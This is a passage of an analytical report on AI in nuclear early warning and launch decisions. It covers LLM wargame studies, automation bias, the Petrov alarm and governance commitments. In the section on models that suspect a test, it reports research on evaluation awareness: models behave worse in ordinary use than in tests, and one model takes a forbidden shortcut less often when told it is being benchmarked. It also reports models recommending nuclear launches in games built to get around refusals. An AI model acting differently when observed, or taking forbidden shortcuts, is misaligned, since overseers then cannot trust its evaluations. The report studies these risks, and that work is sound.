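| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

GPT-5.2 launched in most runs regardless of language, as did four non-Anthropic models that are not in the table. Using Japanese changed the results only for models that already refrained from launching in some of the English versions.

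Touchent then took the version in which Alpha was winning and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Claude launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80% and 7%. So the language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. Claude had launched in only 40% of runs before Touchent added the one-sentence instruction to write out its analysis in English, which had a far larger effect than any of the pressure sentences in the benchmark.

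When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up moral duty or civilian deaths, although the prompt contained neither. In the English runs of the same version, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs with moral language and 11 of the 17 without it. Touchent can't tell whether the moral language caused the restraint or only accompanied it. Another Claude model translated the prompts, which might have influenced Claude's results, but that doesn't as easily explain Gemini's restraint in Japanese.

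### One model, three different records

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in nine of its 14 games in Payne's study, recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, and launched in at least 93% of its runs in Touchent's. The studies measured different things, but a buyer who read only one would form a very different opinion of the model depending on which one it was.

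The incentives explain much of the difference between the studies' results. In Touchent's game, a launch guaranteed victory and carried no penalty, so a model that did what the prompt asked would launch. The scoring in Payne's games also rewarded escalation, but the other side could strike back. Jensen and colleagues asked models for a recommendation to a real country and gave them no score to maximise.

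None of these percentages therefore estimates how often an AI would launch in a real crisis. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, because the researcher changed one thing and kept the rest the same. They show that the choice of country, the language and even a request to write out the analysis can change a model's advice about nuclear weapons. This matters for any system that is supposed to apply an action threshold, because it should respond the same way to identical reports.

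The games can also help researchers test their theories of escalation. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that researchers have had few real crises to learn from and could use simulations to try out their ideas in many scenarios. It doesn't recommend handing nuclear decisions to machines. Payne makes a similar case but adds that researchers must first establish where the models reason like people and where they don't.

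A language model's behaviour when playing a president is also weak evidence of how software that classifies sensor data will perform. A classifier can mistake a research rocket for a missile, an error that escalation scores don't measure. The studies are more relevant to a language model that summarises warnings or drafts options for a leader, but developers have since replaced the models tested with newer ones, which may behave differently.

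### Models that suspect a test

A further problem is that many newer models recognise when somebody is testing them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always act differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in ordinary use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results a lot, in one direction when the stated objective was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

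A small, tentative experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is consistent with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, which it did in 34% of runs. After peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour", the figure fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line included what the test measured as well as the fact that it was a test, so the result doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's.

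A nuclear game could make a model seem either more or less willing to launch than it would be in real use. A model that thinks the researchers are measuring restraint might hold back only in the game. One that takes the prompt at face value might launch because nobody can get hurt in a board game. Touchent chose the board-game format partly because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. The high launch rates therefore come from a setting designed to get around those refusals.

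### Tests with an uncertain warning

No published experiment seems to have given a model an uncertain missile warning and varied the stated probability of attack, the stakes or the time left. *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game between two language models, includes an early-warning signal, but it works only while a player can see an enemy missile silo, and it never went off. In all 46 matches that ended in a nuclear launch, the loser had no information that a missile was coming, so it is unknown whether a warning would have led it to fire back.

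One of Payne's scenarios comes somewhat closer to an uncertain missile warning. He told the models that intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the opponent was preparing a massive first strike, but their background briefing could describe intelligence confidence as only moderate, "with significant gaps". In one game, Claude noticed the weaker rating and reasoned that acting on flawed intelligence could start the war it was meant to prevent. It began by returning its forces to their starting positions and eventually won. In another, Gemini argued that its chance to strike first was disappearing and chose strategic war by turn 4. These are single games, and Payne didn't vary the confidence level.

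The closest experiment is from an undergraduate thesis that Tao summarises in *AI-nuclear integration*. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read five scenarios about a US-North Korea crisis, each with 25 warning indicators. For each scenario, they estimated the probability of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. Some runs also included a risk assessment that supposedly came from a specialised AI. After each of the first four scenarios, the models were told whether North Korea had launched, so they could judge how reliable the assessments were.

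In the fifth scenario, the indicators didn't look especially dangerous, but the AI assessment gave a 67% chance of a launch and recommended striking first. When given this assessment after four accurate ones, GPT-3.5 struck in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Neither model struck in any of its ten runs without the assessment. Tao calls this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and found it in human participants too.

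The AI assessment was supposedly based on the same 25 indicators the models already had. It may have analyzed them better, but it added no new sensor data. If a government used one AI to assess warnings and another to check the result, the second might agree only because it copied the first. Tao recommends running such systems without passing one's output to the other. The models' explanations might not reveal the copying, since GPT-3.5's explanations for five of its nine strikes cited the indicators and didn't mention the AI assessment.

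Tao also estimated how likely an attack had to be before each model switched to striking first, which was about 54% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for GPT-4. By the threshold formula, the models treated a mistaken strike as only 1.2 to 1.6 times as bad as failing to strike when an attack was coming. The retaliation example in the invented case used a ratio of 100, which gives a threshold of 99%. A first strike on North Korea might have a lower threshold, because it could destroy missiles before they took off. But Tao gave no death tolls, so nobody can calculate what threshold the models should have used.

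A better experiment would state the death tolls and change one thing at a time. With the numbers from the invented case, a model should advise launching only if the probability of a real attack is above 99.94% when a radar report is due in two minutes, or above 99% when there is no time to wait for the report. This test would show whether GPT-5.2's change in behavior under deadlines carries over to missile warnings.

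The experiment would need far more runs than these studies used for each condition. A model that wrongly launched on one in 1,000 warnings would still have a 97% chance of getting through 30 runs without a launch. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was lower than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a mistake. Software can easily complete that many, and Jensen and colleagues collected more than 100 times as many answers. However, the result would hold only for the model version, language and wording tested.

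## Whether a human check stops a false warning

An AI that misjudges a warning does little harm if a person catches the mistake in time. People who rely on such a check often think of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet lieutenant colonel who in 1983 correctly decided that a computer's report of American missiles was false.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command centre near Moscow for the Soviet Union's new Oko warning satellites, when the system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) states that the alert carried the system's highest confidence level and that the rules required Petrov to report it up the chain at once. Instead he called army headquarters and reported a malfunction. No missiles arrived. The satellites had mistaken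 sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles.

In interviews after the Soviet Union collapsed, Petrov gave several reasons for his doubts. He expected a real American attack to be massive, so five missiles made no sense to him as the start of a war. The satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radar operators had also detected nothing, although missiles from the United States would have stayed below their horizon for the first part of the flight. He was never certain, and later put the odds that the warning was false at about even.

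Accounts differ on how close this came to war. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself. He assessed the satellite data and reported to officers above him, who would have informed the military and political leadership. Nazir and Imtiaz think a retaliatory strike would have been "almost certain" if he had reported an attack. Russia's mission to the United Nations disagreed in 2006, stating that nobody would have considered using nuclear weapons based on data from a single system. The mission had an interest in saying so, but the radars would have contradicted the satellites within minutes. Nobody can now establish whether Petrov's superiors would have waited for the radars, and much of what is known about that night comes from Petrov himself.

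### Petrov's doubts as probabilities

Petrov's reasons can be expressed using Bayes' rule. Suppose the tension of 1983 had raised the prior probability of an attack to 1 in 1,000, and the unproven satellites detected 99% of attacks but gave a false alarm 1% of the time when there was no attack. After an alarm, the probability of an attack would be 9%. Now suppose that only 1% of real attacks would begin with five missiles or fewer, compared with half of all false alarms. A warning of so few missiles would divide the odds by 50, lowering the probability to about 0.2%. If reliable radars then detected nothing when they should have, it would fall to about 0.002%.

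A machine can do this arithmetic faster than an officer can while a siren is sounding. Its developers would have to give it a prior, a model of what attacks look like and, hardest of all, a realistic estimate of how often it fails. Nazir and Imtiaz write that Petrov overrode the system because he understood how the satellites worked and knew they could fail. A machine's estimate would come largely from its developers' tests, and tests that missed the effect of sunlight on clouds would have made that estimate too low.

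Political context might not have helped a machine recognise the false warning of September 1983. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat. In this case, however, the context pointed towards war. US-Soviet relations were at their worst since the Cuban missile crisis, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. A machine that took this into account would have given a higher probability of attack than one that didn't. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) raises the related problem that data from peacetime differ from data in a crisis. A machine trained on peacetime data could therefore be least reliable in a crisis, when leaders most need it.

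Petrov's main argument, that a real attack would involve many missiles, would also fail in other cases. NORAD's false alarm of 1979 showed more than 200 missiles, so his argument would not have exposed it as false. An attacker who knew that the other side dismissed small attacks could open with five missiles aimed at command posts. This matters more for a machine than for Petrov, because a machine would apply the rule every time and an adversary could plan around it.

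Petrov arguably also reported the wrong thing. If he thought the odds were even, "malfunction" expressed far more certainty than he had. He could have reported five apparent missiles, no radar confirmation and serious doubts. This would have been safe if his superiors were going to check the radars before acting. But if they were equally likely to launch whether or not the attack was real, reporting the apparent missiles would have been like launching with some fixed probability. That probability cancels out of the threshold formula, so Petrov would have needed the same 99% certainty to report them as a leader needs to launch. How much doubt an officer should pass on therefore depends on how well his superiors check warnings.

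### Playing the president

A president who receives a warning has to judge whether it is true and also choose a response. Sharon Weiner, of American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation that puts the player in this position as the American president. D’Agostino (2022), in *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*, describes how an alarm sounds, an officer leads the president to a secure facility, and a clock counts down from 15 minutes while Strategic Command presses for a decision. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the president chooses between retaliatory strikes that would kill from 5 million to 45 million people.

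Between September and December 2021, Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations with Princeton students and Washington policy professionals recruited by the university's Program on Science and Global Security. They recorded what participants did, interviewed them afterwards and published the transcripts in *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025). They concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any US president facing an incoming strike would meet the basic expectations of rational decision-making.

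The participants were students and policy staff, not presidents, and no lives were at stake in the simulation. But they had 15 minutes, about twice the time to deliberate in Blair's timeline, so a real president would have a harder task in that respect. The study is mainly evidence about how people choose a response, and weaker evidence about how well they can tell a false alarm from a real attack.

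### Experiments on automation bias

It is easier to measure whether people catch a machine's errors when the task has a known right answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own answer.

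Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When an AI advised them, those who knew least about AI switched in about 20% of rounds, those with a moderate background in AI in 25%, and those with the most in 16%. People also switched more when the task was harder, and less when they had done well in practice. Switching wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was often correct. But the pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could leave officers more inclined to follow it than no introduction.

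In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
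|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8% | 18% |
| Didn't switch when the AI was right (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues think military training and experience with AI may explain this, though they can't prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI became much more familiar to everyone in between.

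They describe the bottom row as people rejecting correct advice, and conclude that distrust of AI was more common than excessive trust. The figures probably overstate distrust. The number of rounds counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that the design would produce, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer and the participant had no reason to switch.

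The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" (8.5%) as when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and trusting a tested adviser more would usually be sensible outside the laboratory. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Petrov's satellite system also assigned its highest confidence level to a false warning.

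Withholding judgement is often the best response to an uncertain missile warning, but in other experiments AI advice made people less willing to do it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions that were designed so that the AI's advice was wrong, and let them decline to answer. When the advice was available, almost nobody declined, whether they had asked for it or it appeared on the screen unasked. People with the advice were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made people with the advice more cautious, but they were still much less cautious than people without it.

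An AI assistant can make people worse at catching errors without much changing their average accuracy. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people checked an AI's answers. They were right 62.5% of the time on their own, and 61.7% or 64.5% of the time with help, depending on which of two AI assistants they used. But help from an assistant cut the share of wrong answers they caught from 36.7% to 20.6%. Better results on the correct answers offset this loss. In nuclear warning, better results on correct reports don't make up for missed errors, because one uncaught false alarm could kill more people than any number of correctly approved routine reports would save.

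None of these tasks involved nuclear weapons. In the nuclear scenarios that Tao tested, both people and models gave too much weight to an AI's assessment. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI advice may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. This argument is still theoretical, and an AI adviser that recommended waiting could have the opposite effect.

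### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

Two cases from the 2026 Iran war show how human review worked outside the laboratory. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring. The report said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (Raw Story, 2026), which summarises CNN's story.

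American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. They called off the operation after officials found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). Military aircraft were already in the air by then (Keating, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, 2026). One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and boarding a ship need not lead to war, but China might well have responded with force.

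Neither the analyst nor the people who passed on the report caught the error. Someone caught it shortly before the boarding, but the public accounts don't explain how, so it isn't clear whether a routine check worked or someone happened to notice. Ships are slow enough to allow a check that takes hours, but the same check would have come too late if the report had concerned a missile ten minutes from impact.

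Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that poor analysts have always left out where their data came from and how uncertain they were. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about its sources. By the time such an assessment reaches a commander, several people may have put their names to it without any of them checking the original document.

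### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Agahi. The US military was using Palantir's Maven system, which combines intelligence and helps select targets. Keating writes that outdated data in the system was the likely cause.

AI's role in the strike is disputed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) relays press reports in which US officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario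 Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026).

If a person did approve the strike, an out-of-date record would explain how they could have missed the mistake without being careless. An officer who compared the recommendation with the same record would have found a match. Only something from outside the record, such as a recent photograph of the building, could have exposed the mistake.

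The pace probably made such a search less likely. American forces hit about 1,000 targets that day, or one every 86 seconds on average, though planners may have chosen many of them in advance and reviewed several at once. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army unit had earlier used Maven to do with 20 people what took more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of the people the software replaced might have known what a building was now used for, or had time to find out.

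Keating reports that Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. This could catch old data, but the same system does both reviews.

### When approval adds nothing

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that today's AI could lead to nuclear war even with people in charge. It could amplify blind spots in human thinking, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. In a 2025 talk, *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin asked what "in the loop" means if the president is informed only by "screens driven by GPT". The president could then make the final decision while relying on AI for all the information behind it.

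An officer's approval is evidence of an attack only if the officer is more likely to approve a real warning than a false one. Suppose the officer sees only the AI's conclusion, which looks the same in both cases, and approves it 95% of the time. The approval then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a warning that was 90% likely to be real is still 90% likely to be real after the officer approves it, even though two parties now appear to agree.

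In the invented case, the officer's approval would have to raise the probability that the warning is real from 90% to 99% to justify retaliation. An officer who approves every real warning would therefore have to reject at least 91% of false ones. The cadets, who followed wrong advice about 8% of the time, would just meet this standard, but the comparable group from the public, at 18%, would not. Both groups could look at the aircraft themselves, whereas an officer given only the AI's conclusion could not examine the evidence behind it.

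However, a person can help judge a warning without having any new data. Petrov had the same satellite report as the computer, but he doubted it because it showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to involve many more. If his screen had shown only "attack, high confidence", he could not have used his best argument. Nazir and Imtiaz make a similar point about a future official who receives a 94% probability of a launch from a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct.

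Even with a good display, time limits what a person can do. Someone with two minutes to look through thirty pages of evidence will probably read the summary, which the machine writes. Slovic and Lin's worry about too much information is therefore compatible with the worry about too little, because in both cases the machine's output in effect determines what the president notices.

### What makes a check real

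To catch a false warning, an officer most needs evidence that is separate from the AI. Satellite and radar readings, the kind of direct sensor data that exposed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, could reach the officer without passing through the AI. The officer could also record a judgement before seeing the AI's probability, so that the two could differ. This would take perhaps a minute, which an officer would have when considering retaliation but often not when firing interceptors.

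At a meeting that *Angry Planet* covered in *Which Way to Armageddon?*, Nobel laureates called on nuclear-armed states to allow more time for checking information and to require at least two people for any decision to use nuclear force. A second person helps only if they judge the warning independently of the first. If two officers each independently approve 8% of false warnings, both will approve about 0.6%, but if they look at the same misleading screen, the figure could stay close to 8%.

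A warning system can be designed to allow more time. Nazir and Imtiaz describe a proposal called "default-to-delay", in which unusual inputs automatically slow the process down instead of speeding up the alert. An enemy could try to exploit this by creating anomalies before a real attack. This risk would matter most to a country without a secure second-strike force.

The officer must also be free to say no. Petrov broke the reporting rules, and his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the log properly that night. He later said his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, and one of them would probably have reported an attack if on duty in his place. A check that works only when someone disobeys is a poor safeguard. The rules could make refusal the default whenever two sensors disagree, and protect officers who refuse in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

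Officers with this power will sometimes block the response to a real warning. When the response is retaliation, blocking it does far less harm than approving it on a false warning, so it is much better for officers to refuse too often than to approve too often. The reverse is usually true for interceptors, because wrongly blocking a shot could let a missile destroy a city.

Training has to include false alarms. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen the system work correctly for years has little practice in doubting it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation weakens the skills that oversight requires, and that developers should treat the needs of human overseers as seriously as the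 AI's capabilities.

Drills could also test whether a check works. If an officer rejected 32 realistic false warnings in a row, we could be 95% confident that the officer approves fewer than 9% of them, which is roughly the standard for the 90% case. An AI would need far more testing before it could launch without approval. But officers may behave differently when they know that a warning is probably a drill, and the drills need their own equipment, because test data on a live display caused the alarm of 1979.

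In the submarine version of the invented case, the AI reports 90% at most five minutes after the launch, and the officer may have time to check only one thing. Calling the radar site would be more useful than asking the AI to explain its estimate, because the explanation would come from the same data and model as the warning.

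## Rules on handing the launch decision to a machine

No treaty that binds a nuclear-armed state bars it from letting a computer order a nuclear launch. Several governments have promised to keep people in control, but most of these promises are political statements, and few clearly cover the software that produces a warning.

| Commitment | Legal force | Covers the launch order? | Covers warning software? |
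|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Enacted, but as a statement of policy | Yes | No |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | Political promise | Yes | No |
| British and French declarations | Political promise | Yes | In principle |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Recommendation | Yes | Depends on how a state defines its command system |
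| US Senate committee draft for fiscal 2027 | None unless enacted | Yes | No |

### What the promises cover

Under Section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA, American use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the full sentence, which lists three safeguards: the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, gives the heading as "Sense of Congress". The sentence uses "should", where a prohibition would use "shall", and sets no penalty.

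The third safeguard protects the human steps after a president has decided, but it doesn't cover how the president came to believe that an attack was under way. The policy allows AI in early warning, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, an announcement by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section of the act.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter provision in its draft defence bill for fiscal 2027. It would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) also describes the provision as essentially a ban. The committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets,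 which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that month. Its draft would also create a repository of system failures and near misses. If the repository included warning systems, it could start to fill the gap in false-alarm data since the 1980s.

President Biden and President Xi affirmed on 16 November 2024 that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step. But the statement is not legally binding, so a later leader could drop it, and it covers only the decision itself.

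Britain and France have gone further, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, the same wording General Cotton of STRATCOM used in 2025. A warning informs the decision, so the promise should cover warning software. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that no state has fully spelled out which actions are critical. A government could also count an officer's glance at a screen as "involvement" without breaking the promise.

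Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position on AI in nuclear weapons systems when Su and colleagues reviewed the question in October 2025. Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists the receipt of data on ballistic missile launches among the steps that can lead to nuclear use, but Russia has no clear public policy on how much of such a warning AI may produce.

### The votes at the United Nations

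Mexico proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems" and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

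The committee vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives 118 to 9, also with 44 abstentions, which is probably the later vote in the full Assembly. Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that no nuclear weapon state voted in favour, so China presumably abstained.

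General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind even the states that vote for them. What this one covers also depends on how states define "nuclear command, control and communications". Americans include early warning, while Su and colleagues write that in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems. Two governments could therefore accept the resolution and disagree about whether it covers a satellite's missile detector.

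Britain and France voted against the resolution even though its preamble quotes their own promise to keep people involved in "critical" actions. That promise lets each government decide which actions are critical, while the resolution covers the whole command system and asks states to publish how they control it. This difference may partly explain their votes, though that is only a guess. The American vote fits a wider objection to international rules on AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation's warning about "a global governance regime", but the delegation was discussing a companion resolution on military AI in general. According to the United Nations, that resolution passed by 167 to 5, with Russia and the United States both opposed.

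Mexico has kept up the campaign. Its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, told reporters in Madrid in November 2026 that humans must always make any decision to use weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). On 4 December, at a UN conference, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

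### Johnson v. Weinberger

In 1984 Clifford Johnson, who worked with computers at Stanford University, sued Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and asked an American court to rule that launch on warning already gave the decision to machines. Johnson argued that there was so little time that computers, and officers who depended on them, would in effect decide whether to launch. He also argued that the Constitution didn't allow anyone to hand over that power.

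The court dismissed the case, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1988. Neither court decided whether launch on warning was an unlawful delegation. Any limit would therefore have to come from Congress, the president or an agreement with other countries.

Johnson's argument would be almost as hard to answer today. A president who spends two minutes on a warning and then authorises a launch has taken a "positive human action", even if everything the president knows came from software. But the American procedure still differs from automatic launch, because no missiles are launched if the president hesitates, refuses or can't be reached. A machine with launch authority would launch the missiles unless somebody stopped it.

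### A ban or a numerical limit

A government can fairly easily write a ban on delegating the launch decision to a machine and check that its own systems comply. Its engineers can trace whether any path leads from the software to the launch crews without passing through a person. Another country can't check this, because no state would open its launch system to a rival's inspectors.

A government could obey a ban on letting a machine decide to launch and still run a growing risk of accidental war. If a false warning convinces officers once every ten years that an attack is under way, and the president launches on one in 100 such warnings, there will be an average of one mistaken launch every 1,000 years. If a new AI makes these false warnings ten times as frequent, the average rises to one every 100 years, even though the president still makes every launch decision.

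In their 2024 essay *Beyond human-in-the-loop*, Saltini and Pan proposed a different kind of rule, a numerical limit on the chance of an accidental launch. The limit covers sensors, software, officers and the president together, since a mistaken launch counts whichever of them caused it. It also allows AI that makes the whole system safer, but it is difficult to show that a system meets the limit.

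If a mistaken launch would start a war that killed 200 million people, limiting the chance of one to 1 in 10 million a year would allow 20 expected deaths a year. The same limit applied to each alarm would be much looser. At the Cold War rate of about 143 display conferences a year, it would allow one mistaken launch in about 70,000 years, while the yearly limit would require a failure rate of about 1 in 1.4 billion per alarm.

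### Thirty million trials

Suppose the system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system has a small probability p of failing on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show at that confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, they need about 30 million trials without a failure, or about 47 million in total if the system fails once. Meeting the stricter limit of 1 in 1.4 billion per alarm would take more than 4 billion trials without a failure.

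Collecting 30 million trials from real alarms would take about 210,000 years at the old American rate. A thousand copies of the software, each working through simulated ten-minute crises in real time, would finish that many in about seven months.

But the formula applies only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty million small variations on a hundred scenarios are closer to a hundred independent trials than to thirty million. And if the simulator leaves out a fault that occurs on one in 100,000 real occasions and always causes a launch, the system could pass every test and still have a failure rate 100 times the limit.

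Engineers usually reduce the number of trials needed by testing safeguards separately. If a launch requires two independent safeguards to fail, and each fails no more than once in about 3,200 trials, the combined rate is at most about 1 in 10 million. Each safeguard then needs only about 9,500 trials without a failure. But if a shared fault defeats both safeguards once in 10,000 occasions, the combined rate is at least 1,000 times the limit of 1 in 10 million, however well each safeguard performs when tested alone.

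A person can be one of the safeguards. If the officer followed wrong advice about 8% of the time, as the West Point cadets did, the AI could wrongly report an attack on up to one occasion in 800,000, and 2.4 million trials without an error would be enough to show that it met this limit. That assumes the officer is no more likely to make mistakes on the warnings that fool the AI, which is hard to believe when the officer sees only what the AI displays.

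### The limits for accidental detonation

The United States already applies numerical limits of this size to its warheads. Since 1968, it has required that the chance of a warhead detonating accidentally in normal conditions not exceed one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime. The limit is one in a million for each accident, such as a fire or a plane crash.

Designers rely on physics, rather than three million test crashes, to show that a warhead is very unlikely to detonate in an accident. A "strong link" blocks the electrical path to the detonators until it receives a particular pattern of signals, which a fire or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part the warhead needs in order to detonate, and it is built to fail in heat before the strong link does. Designers can test the parts and calculate how they will behave together.

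Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, contrasts modern AI with older systems such as Patriot and Aegis, whose fixed rules let engineers trace how an input produced an output. Engineers can't trace a neural network's output in the same way, and they can't reliably predict what the network will do in conditions that differ from its training data.

Designers could still put something like a strong link between the AI and the missiles, such as a simple device that passes on a launch order only if two people enter codes that the AI never has. They could then estimate the chance of a launch without human action much as they estimate the chance of an accidental detonation. So a government that took a numerical limit seriously would probably ban delegation anyway in order to meet it. The device would not prevent a launch if people believed a false warning and entered the codes.

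That part of the risk is far above the limit even without new AI. Barrett and colleagues' average estimate, which is very uncertain, is 2% a year. That is 200,000 times a limit of 1 in 10 million, and no plausible correction would close the gap. An absolute limit could therefore rule out the existing system along with any AI. It might be more practical to require that new software doesn't increase the risk. Testers could compare the system with and without the software on the same old alarms and simulated faults, although this would measure only relative safety.

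### Fail-safe reviews

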